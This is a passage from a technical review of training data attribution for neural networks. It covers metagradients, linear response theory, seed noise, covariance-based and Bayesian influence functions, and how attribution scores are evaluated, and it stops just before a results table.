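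From this they built an estimate of each example's error that doesn't require retraining. On the two networks trained on digits, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors across 4,992 training examples. Those correlations are high enough to flag the least reliable scores, though nobody has tested the estimate on a large language model.

Linearisation causes nearly all the remaining error in *MAGIC*, but only part of it in these experiments. The AdamW formula also replaces each Hessian with an average of products of gradients, and for the language models it uses only a small random subset of the parameters. The low figures for Llama 3.2-1B could be due as much to these approximations as to curvature.

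Deng and colleagues found the same trade-off when they used the scores to choose data during training. They scored each candidate example by its predicted effect a fixed number of steps ahead. Looking further ahead captures more of an example's effect but also adds error. For the perceptron, the best horizon they tried was 5 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-2}$, 10 steps at $10^{-3}$ and 25 steps at $10^{-4}$.

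### Derivatives through 30,518 steps

Deng and colleagues checked their predictions on runs of fewer than 100 steps. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) computed the exact derivative for language models that learned a skill from scratch over tens of thousands of steps. They trained GPT-2-style models with 86 million and 152 million parameters on half web text and half synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four formats: worked examples, single facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, descriptions in words, and short code traces. The training data included problems that multiply and then add. The test was 200 problems that add and then multiply, an order the models never saw in training.

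For the 86-million-parameter model, the backward calculation broke down. The sensitivity vector that it carries back through training grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, and over 30,518 steps this compounds to

$$1.004^{30518}\approx8\times10^{52}\qquad\text{or}\qquad1.005^{30518}\approx10^{66}.$$

The largest number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about $3.4\times10^{38}$. A vector that starts at size 1 would pass this limit after 18,000 to 22,000 steps backward, so the first 27% to 42% of the run would have no usable scores. In practice, 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined, slightly more than this rough estimate.

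Storing these numbers in arithmetic with a wider range would not make them useful. If a disturbance grows by a factor of a thousand before training ends, it must start a thousand times smaller to finish within the range where the response is linear. With growth of $10^{53}$, the largest allowable starting disturbance is far smaller than any change a person could make to a dataset. The real disturbance stops growing once the parameters reach a region that curves differently, as in the two-valley loss, but the derivative contains no information about where that happens.

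Lee and colleagues tried capping the length of the sensitivity vector during the backward pass. This left the trained model unchanged and made every score finite, but the LDS was only 0.217 for one random seed and 0.168 for another. Each figure comes from 12 retrained models, so few that chance alone typically produces correlations of around 0.3 in either direction. The results are consistent with no relationship or a moderate one, but not with anything close to 0.96. They also don't measure linearisation error alone, because each time the cap takes effect, it shrinks the scores of all earlier examples relative to later ones, and the result is no longer the derivative.

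Making the optimiser smoother did not fix the problem either. With a constant of $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-2}$ added under Adam's square root, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 189 for the standard recipe. No tested value both let the model learn arithmetic and gave stable scores for the full run.

### Windows of 100 steps

Lee and colleagues then limited the calculation to short training windows. They continued training a saved model on new text for a small number of steps and scored only the 512-token blocks used in those steps. To check the scores, they removed random 1% subsets of the blocks and retrained from the same saved model.

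The four windows for the larger model started when it solved 0, 17, 89 and 174 of the 200 problems. Each window had 100 steps with 512 blocks per step. The median LDS over eight test problems was 0.991, 0.863, 0.992 and 0.991, respectively. Linear prediction worked well in all four windows, but least well in the second, when the skill was just appearing.

A much simpler method multiplies each block's gradient by the test gradient at the start of the window. In the six windows where it was compared with the exact derivative, its LDS was between −0.08 and 0.21. The exact derivative scored between 0.57 and 0.99 on the same retrained models. So how later training changes an example's effect matters even over 100 steps or fewer.

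The smaller model shows how quickly the accuracy can disappear:

| Steps in the window | Blocks per step | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 512 | 0.90 to 0.99 |
| 100 | 128 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 256 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 200 | 256 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 256 | −0.08 |

A window with 64 blocks per step had an LDS of 0.08, but for a fixed amount of data a smaller batch also means more steps, so Lee and colleagues could not separate the effect of batch size from that of the number of steps. The growth of the sensitivity vector does not explain the failure at 400 steps either, because at 0.4% to 0.5% per step the vector would grow only five- to sevenfold. The growth rate may have been higher in those windows, or the response may have become rough without much growth in the derivative. Lee and colleagues did not test which of these happened.

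Short windows also exclude much of the interesting behaviour. Accuracy changed by only a few problems out of 200 in the windows where it was measured. The scores therefore explain a gradual fall in the loss, but not the later jump in accuracy.

A large, sustained change can have a very different effect from the one average scores suggest. In the 100-step windows, worked examples appeared among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks more than twice as often as expected from their share of the data, and their average score was close to zero. Lee and colleagues then removed all of them, an eighth of the blocks, and trained for eight passes through the rest. The models solved none of the 200 problems, whereas models that had lost the same number of random blocks solved 148 on average. The average score of worked examples would have led one to expect little difference. This is not a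 direct test of the scores, since it measures accuracy instead of loss and covers more training. Worked examples also share the format of the test.

A ranking of individual blocks that predicted the results of retraining almost perfectly in one run was nearly useless for another. In four windows that used identical blocks but differed in batch size, optimiser or smoothing constant, the rank correlations between the scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.09. Changing the random seed gave correlations of 0.00 to 0.08. The broader pattern did recur, with worked examples and single facts over-represented at both extremes of the rankings.

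### Why the results differ

*MAGIC* and *MathaMAGICal* use the same kind of derivative and, in these comparisons, remove the same share of the data. Their results range from nearly perfect to no better than chance, so the difference must come from the training runs.

| Run | Starting point | Steps | LDS, 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style model, Chen and colleagues | pretrained model | 256 | 0.995 |
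| 152-million-parameter model, Lee and colleagues | saved during training | 100 | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| ResNet-9, Ilyas and Engstrom | from scratch | 600 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-9, Chen and colleagues | from scratch | 2,000 | 0.909 |
| 86-million-parameter model, Lee and colleagues | saved during training | 400 | −0.08 |
| 86-million-parameter model, Lee and colleagues | from scratch | 30,518 | 0.17 to 0.22 (capped) |

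Run length explains part of the pattern. The full run in *MathaMAGICal* was about 50 times as long as Ilyas and Engstrom's image training. Growth of 0.45% per step is harmless over 600 steps, where it compounds to a factor of 15, but ruinous over 30,000. Length cannot be the whole explanation, though, because ResNet-9 remained predictable over 2,000 steps while the small language model did not over 400.

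Smoothness probably explains much of that contrast. Ilyas and Engstrom chose the design of their image network to make training smooth. Lee and colleagues used the same smoothing constant that Ilyas and Engstrom used for Gemma-2B. Without the constant, the scores were not finite, and with it, training was smooth enough only for short windows. Lee and colleagues' models were also learning a new skill, which may make the outcome more sensitive to small changes.

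For the language models, the learning rate also matters. Multiplying it by the number of steps gives a rough limit on how far AdamW can move each parameter. This limit is 0.0013 in Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning, 0.02 in the 100-step windows and 0.08 in the 400-step window, and the LDS falls as the limit rises. The limit is only a rough guide, however. It was 0.008 for Deng and colleagues' perceptron at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, but the correlation was only 0.29 on the harder task of ranking single examples skipped at single steps.

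Starting from a pretrained model makes the response easier to predict, partly because so little training remains, but it also leaves most of the training data out of the attribution. Chen and colleagues reached an LDS of 0.995 for the 2,048 passages used to fine-tune their language model, but they did not score the 896,000 pretraining passages, from which the model learned most of its English.

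## One training run and the average over many runs

A random seed sets a network's initial parameters and the order of its training examples, so there are two ways to ask what the network would have done without a certain document. The single-run question is how this run would have ended with the same seed. The average question is how the average outcome over many seeds would change. *MAGIC* addressed the single-run question, while the leave-one-out test on GPT-2 averaged over 50 seeds. The answers can differ, so a ranking of examples that is accurate for one run can be nearly useless for another.

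### How random seeds hide a small effect

Let $Y$ be a model's output after training on all the data and $Y'$ its output after training without one example. The average effect of the removal is $\Delta = E[Y'] - E[Y]$. If a method predicts an effect of $s$, its expected squared error against one pair of runs is

$$E\big[(Y'-Y-s)^2\big] = (\Delta - s)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(Y'-Y).$$

This is the bias–variance split. The term $(\Delta-s)^2$ is the method's own error. The variance comes from the seeds, and no prediction of the average effect can reduce it. If the seeds are independent and the outputs have standard deviation $\sigma$, the variance is $2\sigma^2$. Averaging $k$ runs on each side lowers it to $2\sigma^2/k$.

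Seed noise also limits correlations. Suppose the average effects of removing different examples have standard deviation $\tau$, and we compare them all with the same baseline. Even a perfect method then has an expected correlation with the retraining results of only about

$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2/k}}.$$

If $\tau$ is 0.001 and $\sigma$ is 0.01, this is 0.10 with one retrained model per example, 0.71 with 100 and 0.89 with 400.

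Mlodozeniec and colleagues found this pattern in a small network that predicts the strength of concrete from its ingredients. They predicted the effect of removing a single training example by taking the derivative through every training step. The correlation with individual retrained models was close to zero, but it approached 0.9 when they averaged over hundreds of seeds. They conclude that leave-one-out still works but is noisy.

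Different seeds can't explain every earlier failure. Bae and colleagues kept the initial parameters and the order of examples the same when they retrained from scratch, and their correlations were still near zero.

Keeping the seed fixed reduces the noise if the paired runs stay close together. If their outputs each have variance $\sigma^2$ and have correlation $r$, the variance of the difference is $2\sigma^2(1-r)$, so a correlation of 0.99 reduces the variance as much as using 100 times as many independent runs. But if a tiny change in the data leads to a very different result, sharing a seed is little better than choosing a new one.

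### Van Kampen's objection

Physicists have argued about the same sensitivity since the 1970s. Linear response theory uses Green's functions to predict, for example, how the current in a wire responds to a weak electric field. In 1971 the Dutch physicist Nico van Kampen published "The Case Against Linear Response Theory", which objected to derivations that linearise the motion of individual particles. In a chaotic system, the distance between two nearby trajectories grows as $e^{\lambda t}$. If the initial distance is $\delta_0$ and the system's typical fluctuations have size $L$, the linear approximation fails after a time of about

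$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{L}{\delta_0}.$$

Because of the logarithm, making the disturbance much smaller adds only a little time. According to *Microscopic chaos and transport in thermostated dynamical systems*, van Kampen estimated that the theory would hold for electrons in a conductor only in fields below $10^{-18}$ volts per centimetre. Experiments confirm linear response in far stronger fields.

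The formula also applies to training. In the full run of *MathaMAGICal*, disturbances grow by about 0.45% per step, so one that starts at a millionth of $L$ reaches $L$ after about 3,100 steps. Making it a thousand times smaller adds only about 1,500 steps, and the total is still far below the run's 30,518.

### How averages can respond linearly

In the two-valley loss, the average endpoint responds in proportion to a small shift in the starting points, although no single run does. Suppose the starting points follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and gradient descent takes each run to the valley on its own side, at −1 or 1. If every starting point shifts right by 0.02, about 1.6% of the runs switch valleys and end 2 units further right, while the others end where they did before. The average endpoint therefore rises by about 0.032. A shift of 0.04 raises it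 by about 0.064.

*Fluctuation-Dissipation* (2008), a review of response theory, answers van Kampen in the same way, by noting that he considered single trajectories, whereas the theory concerns averages over many. Chaos can help, because unstable trajectories mix, which makes the overall distribution more stable. *Steady-State Electrical Conduction in the Periodic Lorentz Gas* gives a rigorous example, in which particles bounce off a regular array of obstacles. Their trajectories separate exponentially, yet the average current responds linearly to a weak field.

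This reply supports the theory's predictions but not the derivation that van Kampen criticised. *Response theory* (2020) calls his objections to that derivation fully justified and says linear response should be expected only on scales where noise has had time to act. A metagradient is a linearised trajectory of the kind he criticised, so the success of linear response in physics is not evidence that metagradients stay accurate over long runs.

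Averaging metagradients over seeds doesn't reliably solve the problem. In the two-valley example with a learning rate of 0.1, the derivative of the final position with respect to the starting point, averaged over all possible runs, has the correct value of 1.6 after 100 steps. But more than 99% of that average comes from the roughly one run in 1,250 that starts within 0.0005 of the hump, so an average over 100 runs would usually be near zero. *Fluctuation-Dissipation* gives a general estimate for chaotic systems, in which the sampling error grows exponentially with time and shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. The review adds that this estimate is pessimistic over short times.

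A better method linearises the distribution of starting points instead of the trajectories. Shifting every start by $\delta$ changes the density from $p(\theta_0)$ to $p(\theta_0-\delta)$, and training then proceeds as before. Only the change in density has to be small. For any output $f$ of the final parameters $\theta_T$, the average response per unit of shift is

$$R = -E\left[f(\theta_T)\,\frac{d\ln p(\theta_0)}{d\theta_0}\right].$$

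For the normal distribution above, this means multiplying each run's final position by its starting position, dividing by 0.25 and averaging over the runs. The answer is again 1.6, but now 100 runs estimate it with a standard error of about 0.12. The formula requires a smooth density and a shift that is small compared with the density's spread, but it doesn't require differentiating through training.

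### Ruelle's conditions and the known failures

Shifting the starting point disturbs a training run once, whereas changing the weight on a training example alters every step that uses it. In the late 1990s, the mathematical physicist David Ruelle studied lasting changes of this kind, asking when the long-run averages of a chaotic system vary smoothly with the system's rules.

The standard sufficient condition is uniform hyperbolicity together with mixing. A system is uniformly hyperbolic if every direction away from a trajectory either expands or contracts, at rates bounded away from zero. It is mixing if correlations between its past and present states fade as the time between them grows. *Linear response, susceptibility and resonances in chaotic toy models* explains why these conditions are enough. The part of a disturbance in the contracting directions dies out. The part in the expanding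 directions contributes a correlation between the system's past and present, which fades because of mixing.

Many systems violate the condition. *Linear response theory for diffeomorphisms with tangencies of stable and unstable manifolds* (2018) describes uniform hyperbolicity as uncommon in physical chaotic systems. *Linear response, or else* (2014) surveys cases where linear response fails, including simple maps that stretch each piece of an interval. *Negative and Nonlinear Response in an Exactly Solved Dynamical Model* analyses particle transport with an irregular, fractal response.

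Linear response nevertheless works in many large systems. *On the validity of linear response theory in high-dimensional deterministic dynamical systems* (Wormell and Gottwald, 2018) offers one explanation, giving conditions under which a large-scale quantity, weakly coupled to many different chaotic parts, responds linearly even if none of the parts does so on its own. Noise helps too, because it smooths the system's distribution.

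Neural network training has some of these features, since random initialisation usually gives a smooth starting distribution and a large network has many parameters. But the flat directions of the loss neither expand nor contract, which rules out uniform hyperbolicity. Most training runs also lower the learning rate and then stop, whereas Ruelle's theory concerns a system that follows fixed rules until its starting point no longer affects its distribution. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) comes closer to that setting by studying algorithms whose weights keep moving while their distribution settles. It connects the stability of these algorithms under changes to the training set with the rate at which correlations decay.

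For a finite run with smooth updates, the average output will usually have a derivative. It is harder to determine how much data one can remove before the response stops being linear, and none of these results gives a figure for a neural network. Even in physics, *Microscopic chaos and transport in thermostated dynamical systems* treats the range over which linear response holds as unsettled for some chaotic systems.

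### The covariance formula

The average response has a simple formula if we know how the distribution of trained parameters depends on the weights of the examples. Write $\ell_i(\theta)$ for the loss on example $i$ and $\beta_i$ for its weight. Suppose that training draws the parameters with probability

$$p_\beta(\theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\beta)}\exp\Big(-\sum_i\beta_i\,\ell_i(\theta)\Big),$$

where $Z(\beta)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Differentiating $\ln Z$ gives $-E[\ell_i]$, so

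$$\frac{\partial \ln p_\beta}{\partial\beta_i} = -\big(\ell_i - E[\ell_i]\big).$$

The average of an output $f$ is $\int f\,p_\beta\,d\theta$, and its derivative is therefore

$$\frac{\partial E[f]}{\partial\beta_i} = -E\big[f\,(\ell_i-E[\ell_i])\big] = -\mathrm{Cov}(f,\ell_i).$$

If parameter settings that fit the example well also tend to have a low test loss, the covariance is positive and extra weight on the example lowers the average test loss. The derivation doesn't need a convex loss, an invertible Hessian or even a minimum, as long as the integrals are finite.

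For the mean of 2, 4 and 9, with loss $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$, this distribution is normal with mean 5 and variance 1/3. The covariance of $\theta$ with the loss on the 9 is −4/3, which is the predicted effect of removing the 9. This prediction equals the ordinary influence score, but the true effect is −2. The covariance formula replaces the conditions for the derivative to exist, but it doesn't make the derivative accurate for a full removal.

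This relation is a form of the fluctuation-dissipation theorem, which connects a system's response to a force with its spontaneous fluctuations. At temperature $T$, in suitable units, the beads on the string jiggle with covariance $T K^{-1}$. An observer could therefore find the string's Green's function by watching the beads, without hanging any weights. If the positions of the first and last beads have a covariance of $0.25\,T$, a unit weight on one lowers the other by 0.25.

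The theorem takes this simple form because the distribution at thermal equilibrium is known. The general formula contains the slope of the log density, as in the expression for $R$ above, and for other systems that slope is often unknown. Chibbaro, Furtlehner and colleagues (2025) note in *Building causation links in stochastic nonlinear systems from data* that covariances of the system's variables are enough to reconstruct the whole response only if the system is linear.

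Stochastic gradient descent may not draw parameters from the assumed distribution. If $\theta$ has probability proportional to $e^{-20f(\theta)}$, where $f$ is the two-valley loss, the covariance formula says that the average position moves by about −19 per unit of extra weight $a$, because a slight tilt makes one valley much more probable than the other. The influence function gives −0.5, which is how far each valley's minimum moves per unit of $a$. If a training run has settled in one valley and can't cross the hump, its final position will change at the influence function's rate.

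A distribution that matches networks trained on the full dataset could still respond wrongly when the data change. In *A Response Theory Probe for Learned Stochastic AI Simulators, Tested on Lorenz-63*, Böger, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in models trained to imitate a noisy, three-variable model of convection. For one type of model, a quarter of the test runs reproduced all the long-run statistics that were checked, and even the total response to a steady force, but not the slow patterns through which the system relaxes.

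### Bayesian influence functions

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* applies the covariance formula to one trained network at a time. The method samples parameters by taking many small gradient steps on the total loss, with random noise added to each step. A spring-like penalty $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2$, added to the loss, keeps the samples near the trained parameters $\theta^s$. The method records the losses on the training and test examples during sampling. The Bayesian influence of one example on another is the negative covariance of their recorded losses.

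If the loss is nearly quadratic around $\theta^s$, the leading term of this covariance is the damped influence function, and the spring provides the damping. The covariance also includes some of the terms that a first-order formula omits, which depend on the curvature of the output and of the example's own loss. However, the result depends on the strength of the spring and the amount of noise.

Those settings can change the counterfactual considerably. In the retraining test on CIFAR-10, the sampler scaled the average loss as if there were 200 training examples, although the training set had about 47,500, and $\gamma$ was 10,000. Together, these settings are equivalent to damping of 50 relative to the average loss, which reduces the response in a direction with curvature 1 to about 2% of its undamped value.

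The researchers compared the predictions with ResNet-9 networks retrained on 100 random subsets of images. Bayesian influence scored about as well as EK-FAC, slightly better with fewer training images to score and slightly worse with more. Both beat a plain product of gradients. When the researchers repeated the experiment with five seeds, the LDS varied substantially from seed to seed, but the methods' scores mostly rose and fell together. The researchers suggest that either the LDS is an unreliable measure or influence functions don't capture the true effects of training examples.

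Seed noise is another possible reason, because only one network was retrained on each subset. The retrained networks also made a single pass through the data, while the network used to compute the scores had made eight. The paper's formula for the LDS correlates predictions across test images within each subset, instead of across subsets for each image, so its LDS values aren't directly comparable with those from other studies.

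Bayesian influence did worse on language. The researchers fine-tuned a 14-million-parameter Pythia model on 100 random halves of a set of 4,096 text sequences. The LDS was 0.110 for Bayesian influence, 0.198 for the product of gradients and 0.221 for EK-FAC, with standard deviations of about 0.11 to 0.13. The 0.110 was the best result from a wide search over the sampler's settings. The researchers blame the sampling, which they expect to improve. They compared running times and looked at examples for larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, but did not retrain them, so the method's accuracy at those sizes is unknown.

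### Predicting a whole distribution of outcomes

In distributional training data attribution, Mlodozeniec and colleagues aim to predict the full distribution of a model's outputs over random seeds, not just the average. An example's distributional influence is any chosen measure of how this distribution differs with and without the example. One can compare the two means or variances, or compute the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

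These measures can pick out different examples. In a small regression problem, removing one training point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but greatly increased the spread between runs. In that case, a developer who wants repeatable training would learn little from scores based on the average prediction.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also ranked 20 random subsets of the concrete data, each with a tenth of the examples removed, using 50 seeds per subset. Only 8% of the top tenth by change in mean were also in the top tenth by change in variance. The overlap was 11% for handwritten digits, and chance would give 10%. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since a variance estimated from 50 runs is typically off by about a fifth. Of the attribution methods they tested, only the derivative through training predicted changes in variance well.

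To predict a distribution without retraining on the reduced data, they train networks with different seeds on all the data and shift each one by its estimated response to the removal. They estimate this response by differentiating through training or, with less computation, by using an influence function. They justify using the influence function with their theorem that the two estimates agree in the limit of long training.

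The theorem replaces convexity with several other conditions:

- The loss must be smooth, and the parameters and their response must stay bounded.
- The learning rates must fall over time, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite. A rate of $1/t$ at step $t$ satisfies this.
- The run must approach a local minimum, not a saddle point, and runs that start near the minima must converge fast enough.
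- At a minimum, the example's gradient must have no component in the flat directions, and the curvature in the other directions must stay clear of zero.

Under these conditions, the response approaches the influence function computed with a pseudoinverse, which inverts the Hessian only in directions where the loss curves. The response can also have a part in the flat directions that depends on the run's history.

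Neither a constant learning rate nor a schedule that reaches zero after a fixed number of steps satisfies the second condition. Real training can still come close to the theorem's prediction. On the concrete data, the correlation between the two kinds of derivative rose to about 0.9 late in training and was higher for smaller learning rates. The output's gradient had only a tiny component in the flat directions, so the part that influence functions leave out had little effect.

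The theorem applies to each run separately, which limits what it implies about the average. If we give the two-valley loss a small extra weight $a$ from the start of training, the minimum in each valley moves by $-a/2$, as the influence function predicts for almost every run. But the hump moves to the right by about $a$, so with the normal starting distribution from before, a fraction of about $0.8a$ of the runs ends at −1 instead of 1. This lowers the average by a further $1.6a$. In total, the average falls by $2.1a$, about four times the influence function's prediction.

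Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove a result for parameters drawn with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta\mathcal{L}(\theta)}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the average training loss and $\beta$ now sets how strongly the samples concentrate at its lowest points. As $\beta$ grows, influence functions become the best small shifts for turning the original distribution into the reweighted one. The result assumes that the reweighted example has the same loss at every global minimum, so changing its weight can't favour one minimum over another. The two-valley case doesn't meet this assumption, because the reweighted example's loss is −1 in one valley and 1 in the other.

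## From an accurate prediction to an attribution

On the beaded string, predicting what happens without a load and dividing the sag among the loads are the same calculation. Under weights of 4 on the first bead and 8 on the last, the first bead sags by 5. The first weight contributes 3 and the last contributes 2, and removing either one raises the first bead by that amount. The fifth premise assumes that a correct prediction of what would change without a training example also measures how much the example contributed, but this fails even in least squares.

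### Contributions that add up and scores that cancel

In the three-point regression, each target contributes $x_iy_i/14$ to the slope. The contributions are 1/14, 4/14 and 18/14, which add up to the slope of 23/14. The influence scores for removing the three points are 0.046, 0.184 and −0.230, which add up to zero.

The scores cancel for the reason that Jaeckel gave for estimators in general: multiplying all the weights by the same constant changes nothing. For a trained model, let $\theta(w)$ minimise the weighted loss $\sum_i w_i\ell_i(\theta)$. Then $\theta(cw)=\theta(w)$ for any positive $c$, and differentiating with respect to $c$ at $c=1$, with all the weights at 1, gives

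$$\sum_i\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial w_i}=0.$$

By the chain rule, the same holds for any output computed from the parameters. The influence formula gives the same result because its terms add up to $-H^{-1}$ times the total gradient, which is zero at any stationary point, whether or not the loss is convex. This is also true with a damped or approximate inverse, since any matrix times zero is zero. Targets behave differently because doubling them all doubles the slope.

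The scores therefore sum to zero whether the model learned a great deal from its data or almost nothing.

A penalty $R(\theta)$ on large parameters changes the total. Raising all the example weights together weakens the penalty relative to the data, and the derivatives add up to $H^{-1}\nabla R(\theta)$, where $H$ includes the curvature of the penalty. Adding $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\theta^2$ to the summed loss of the regression gives a slope of $23/(14+\lambda)$, and the removal scores add up to $-\lambda/(14+\lambda)$ times that slope. With $\lambda=1$, the slope is 1.533 and the scores add up to −0.102, although removing all the data would lower the slope to zero. With $\lambda=1400$, the slope is only 0.016, and the scores account for 99% of it. The scores come close to dividing the whole slope among the examples only when the penalty supplies nearly all the stiffness and the examples act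 almost purely as loads.

Derivatives taken through training give a different total again. Chen and colleagues treat the output as a function of the training examples' weights through the whole learning algorithm, including its optimiser and learning-rate schedule. Under plain gradient descent, multiplying all these weights by $c$ has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by $c$, so the total measures how much the result still depends on the learning rate. In the regression, if training starts from zero and halves the remaining distance at each step, the derivatives add up to all of the slope learned so far after one step, two thirds of it after two steps and 1% after ten. The derivatives therefore come closer to cancelling as training converges. Under AdamW they nearly cancel almost from the start, because the optimiser divides each step by the typical size of the gradients, which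 removes any common factor (apart from the effect of the small constant in the denominator).

### Credit depends on a baseline

A contribution is a difference from some alternative, and someone has to choose the alternative. Yang, Gu and Sun (2025), in *Integrated Influence*, propose choosing a baseline dataset with the same inputs but different targets. The targets then move gradually from their baseline values to their real ones, and each example collects the effect of its own target along the way:

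$$f_{\text{trained}}-f_{\text{baseline}}=\sum_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_i}\,\frac{dy_i}{dt}\,dt.$$

The first factor is the target-response Jacobian, recomputed for the model at each point of the path. By construction, the contributions add up to the full difference between the two models.

In the regression, a baseline with all targets at zero gives the contributions above, 1/14, 4/14 and 18/14. A baseline with all targets at 3 gives −2/14, −2/14 and 9/14, which add up to 5/14, the fitted slope minus the baseline slope. Changing the baseline targets from zero to 3 therefore changes the first two points' contributions from positive to negative.

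Yang and colleagues show that, for squared error, an influence function also has a baseline: the model's own predictions. Retraining the converged regression on those predictions returns the same model, so there is no difference to divide among the examples, which also explains why the scores cancel. With this baseline, an example the model fits perfectly gets a score of zero.

Replacing the score with the exact effect of removal doesn't solve this problem. Without the third point, the remaining two lie on a line of slope 1. Removing either one leaves the slope at 1, so each has a leave-one-out effect of zero, even though the slope comes entirely from these two points. With a baseline of zero, their targets contribute 0.2 and 0.8 to the slope. Similarly, if a training set contains a document twice, removing one copy may change nothing even though the model learned a fact only from that document.

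Requiring the contributions to add up also doesn't settle how to divide the credit. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) mentions several alternatives, including Shapley values, from cooperative game theory. An example's Shapley value is the change from adding it to the training set, averaged over every order in which the examples could be added. If we set the slope without any data to zero, the three Shapley values are 0.300, 0.196 and 1.146. They add up to the slope, but they give the first point more credit than the second, whereas the target contributions give the second four times as much as the first.

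TracIn instead scores examples during training. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes an example's score as the sum, over the steps that used it, of the learning rate times the product of the example's gradient and the test gradient. To first order, the scores add up to the total fall in the test loss. Summing each point's contributions to the regression slope in the same way gives −0.11, −0.45 and 2.20 after ten steps and −2.18, −8.71 and 12.54 after a hundred. Both sets add up to about 1.64. The slope has almost stopped changing by the tenth step, but the three points keep moving it in opposing directions, so their totals keep growing in magnitude.

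| Quantity | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target contributions, baseline 0 | 0.071 | 0.286 | 1.286 | 1.643 |
| Target contributions, baseline 3 | −0.143 | −0.143 | 0.643 | 0.357 |
| Shapley values | 0.300 | 0.196 | 1.146 | 1.643 |
| Influence scores for removal | 0.046 | 0.184 | −0.230 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out effects | 0.049 | 0.257 | −0.643 | −0.336 |

Influence scores measure marginal sensitivity, or how an output responds to a small change in one example's weight while all the other examples stay in place. That is enough for marginal decisions, such as which labels to check by hand, which few examples to drop or which source to weight slightly more in the next run, but not for deciding what share of a model's ability came from each author. Payments in proportion to the scores would add up to zero, so some authors would owe money, and the owners of duplicated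 work could receive nothing. Sindlinger and colleagues list unfair compensation and unwarranted blame among the risks of using influence estimates.

### What an evaluation score can certify

Most attribution scores rest on an assumption that Dagli and colleagues state explicitly: the effect of removing a set of examples is roughly the sum of their individual scores. The usual tests check only part of this assumption. In the regression, the influence scores rank the three removals correctly, so their rank correlation with the true effects is 1, even though the largest effect is 2.8 times its score. As *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out, any strictly increasing transformation of the predictions would leave that correlation unchanged.

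The LDS also doesn't depend on the total of the scores. Its subsets normally all have the same size, so adding a constant to every example's score shifts every prediction by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. For example, subtracting 0.548 from each of the three influence scores makes them add up to −1.643, the negative of the whole slope, without changing the LDS. A high LDS therefore doesn't show whether the scores cancel or divide up the whole output.

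The $R^2$ that Geertsema and Geertsema used to compare predictions with refitted models does depend on size, because it allows no rescaling. It splits into three parts:

$$R^2=2\rho\alpha-\alpha^2-\beta^2.$$

Here $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation between predicted and actual effects, $\alpha$ is the spread of the predictions divided by the spread of the actual effects, and $\beta$ is the difference between their means, in units of the actual spread. For the three removals, $\rho$ is 0.994, $\alpha$ is 0.447 and $\beta$ is 0.291, so $R^2$ is 0.60. Dividing all the scores by ten leaves both correlations unchanged but lowers $R^2$ to about zero. But even an $R^2$ of 1 would show only that the counterfactual predictions are correct. For the two points on the line of slope 1, predictions of zero are exactly right, yet they don't explain where the slope came from.

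A low LDS is also hard to interpret, because seed noise limits the LDS just as it limits correlations for single removals. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) measured this noise in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* as $\lambda$, the variance between seeds divided by the variance between subsets. Their median values of $\lambda$ imply the following limits for a perfect method.

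| Data and model | $\lambda$ | 1 run per subset | 5 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| QNLI (question answering), BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

An LDS of 0.45 from single runs on CIFAR-10 could thus come from a nearly perfect predictor of the average outcome, while the same figure on QNLI would be mediocre. Vary and colleagues estimate the seed variance from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it, which let them reproduce the standard five-seed LDS with two to five times fewer retrained models. Tests that keep the seed fixed, as in *MAGIC*, evaluate predictions for a single run and don't have this limit.

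Researchers also judge attribution methods by how well the methods find wrong labels or select training data. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) notes that these tests usually take less computation but only partly measure a method's quality.

### Removing grammar and facts from the training text

Sindlinger and colleagues ran a test closer to what people usually mean by attribution. They removed every sentence of a certain kind from a training corpus, checked that the model lost the matching ability, and then tested whether influence methods gave the removed sentences high scores.

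They trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. For grammar, they chose four phenomena:

- Reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself" rather than "herself".
- Negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation or a question.
- "There" with a quantifier, as in "There are few cars" rather than "all cars".
- Wh-islands, as in "Which girls ran?" rather than "Which ran girls?"

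For facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, they removed sentences that mentioned both entities, and sentences that mentioned only one if that entity was not too common. They repeated the fact experiment with a model trained on Wikipedia.

For each phenomenon or fact, they compared a model trained on all the text with one trained on the filtered text. They kept only the test items that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. Each item pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one. They ranked about five million training sentences by the difference between each training sentence's scores for the correct and incorrect sentences, and counted how many of the top ten had the property that the filter removed.

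They tested three methods. GradSim compares gradients without any Hessian, TrackStar replaces the Hessian with an average of products of gradients, and the third method uses K-FAC. All three scale the gradients to unit length, so the study tests rankings only. The results for the 5.6-billion-token model were:

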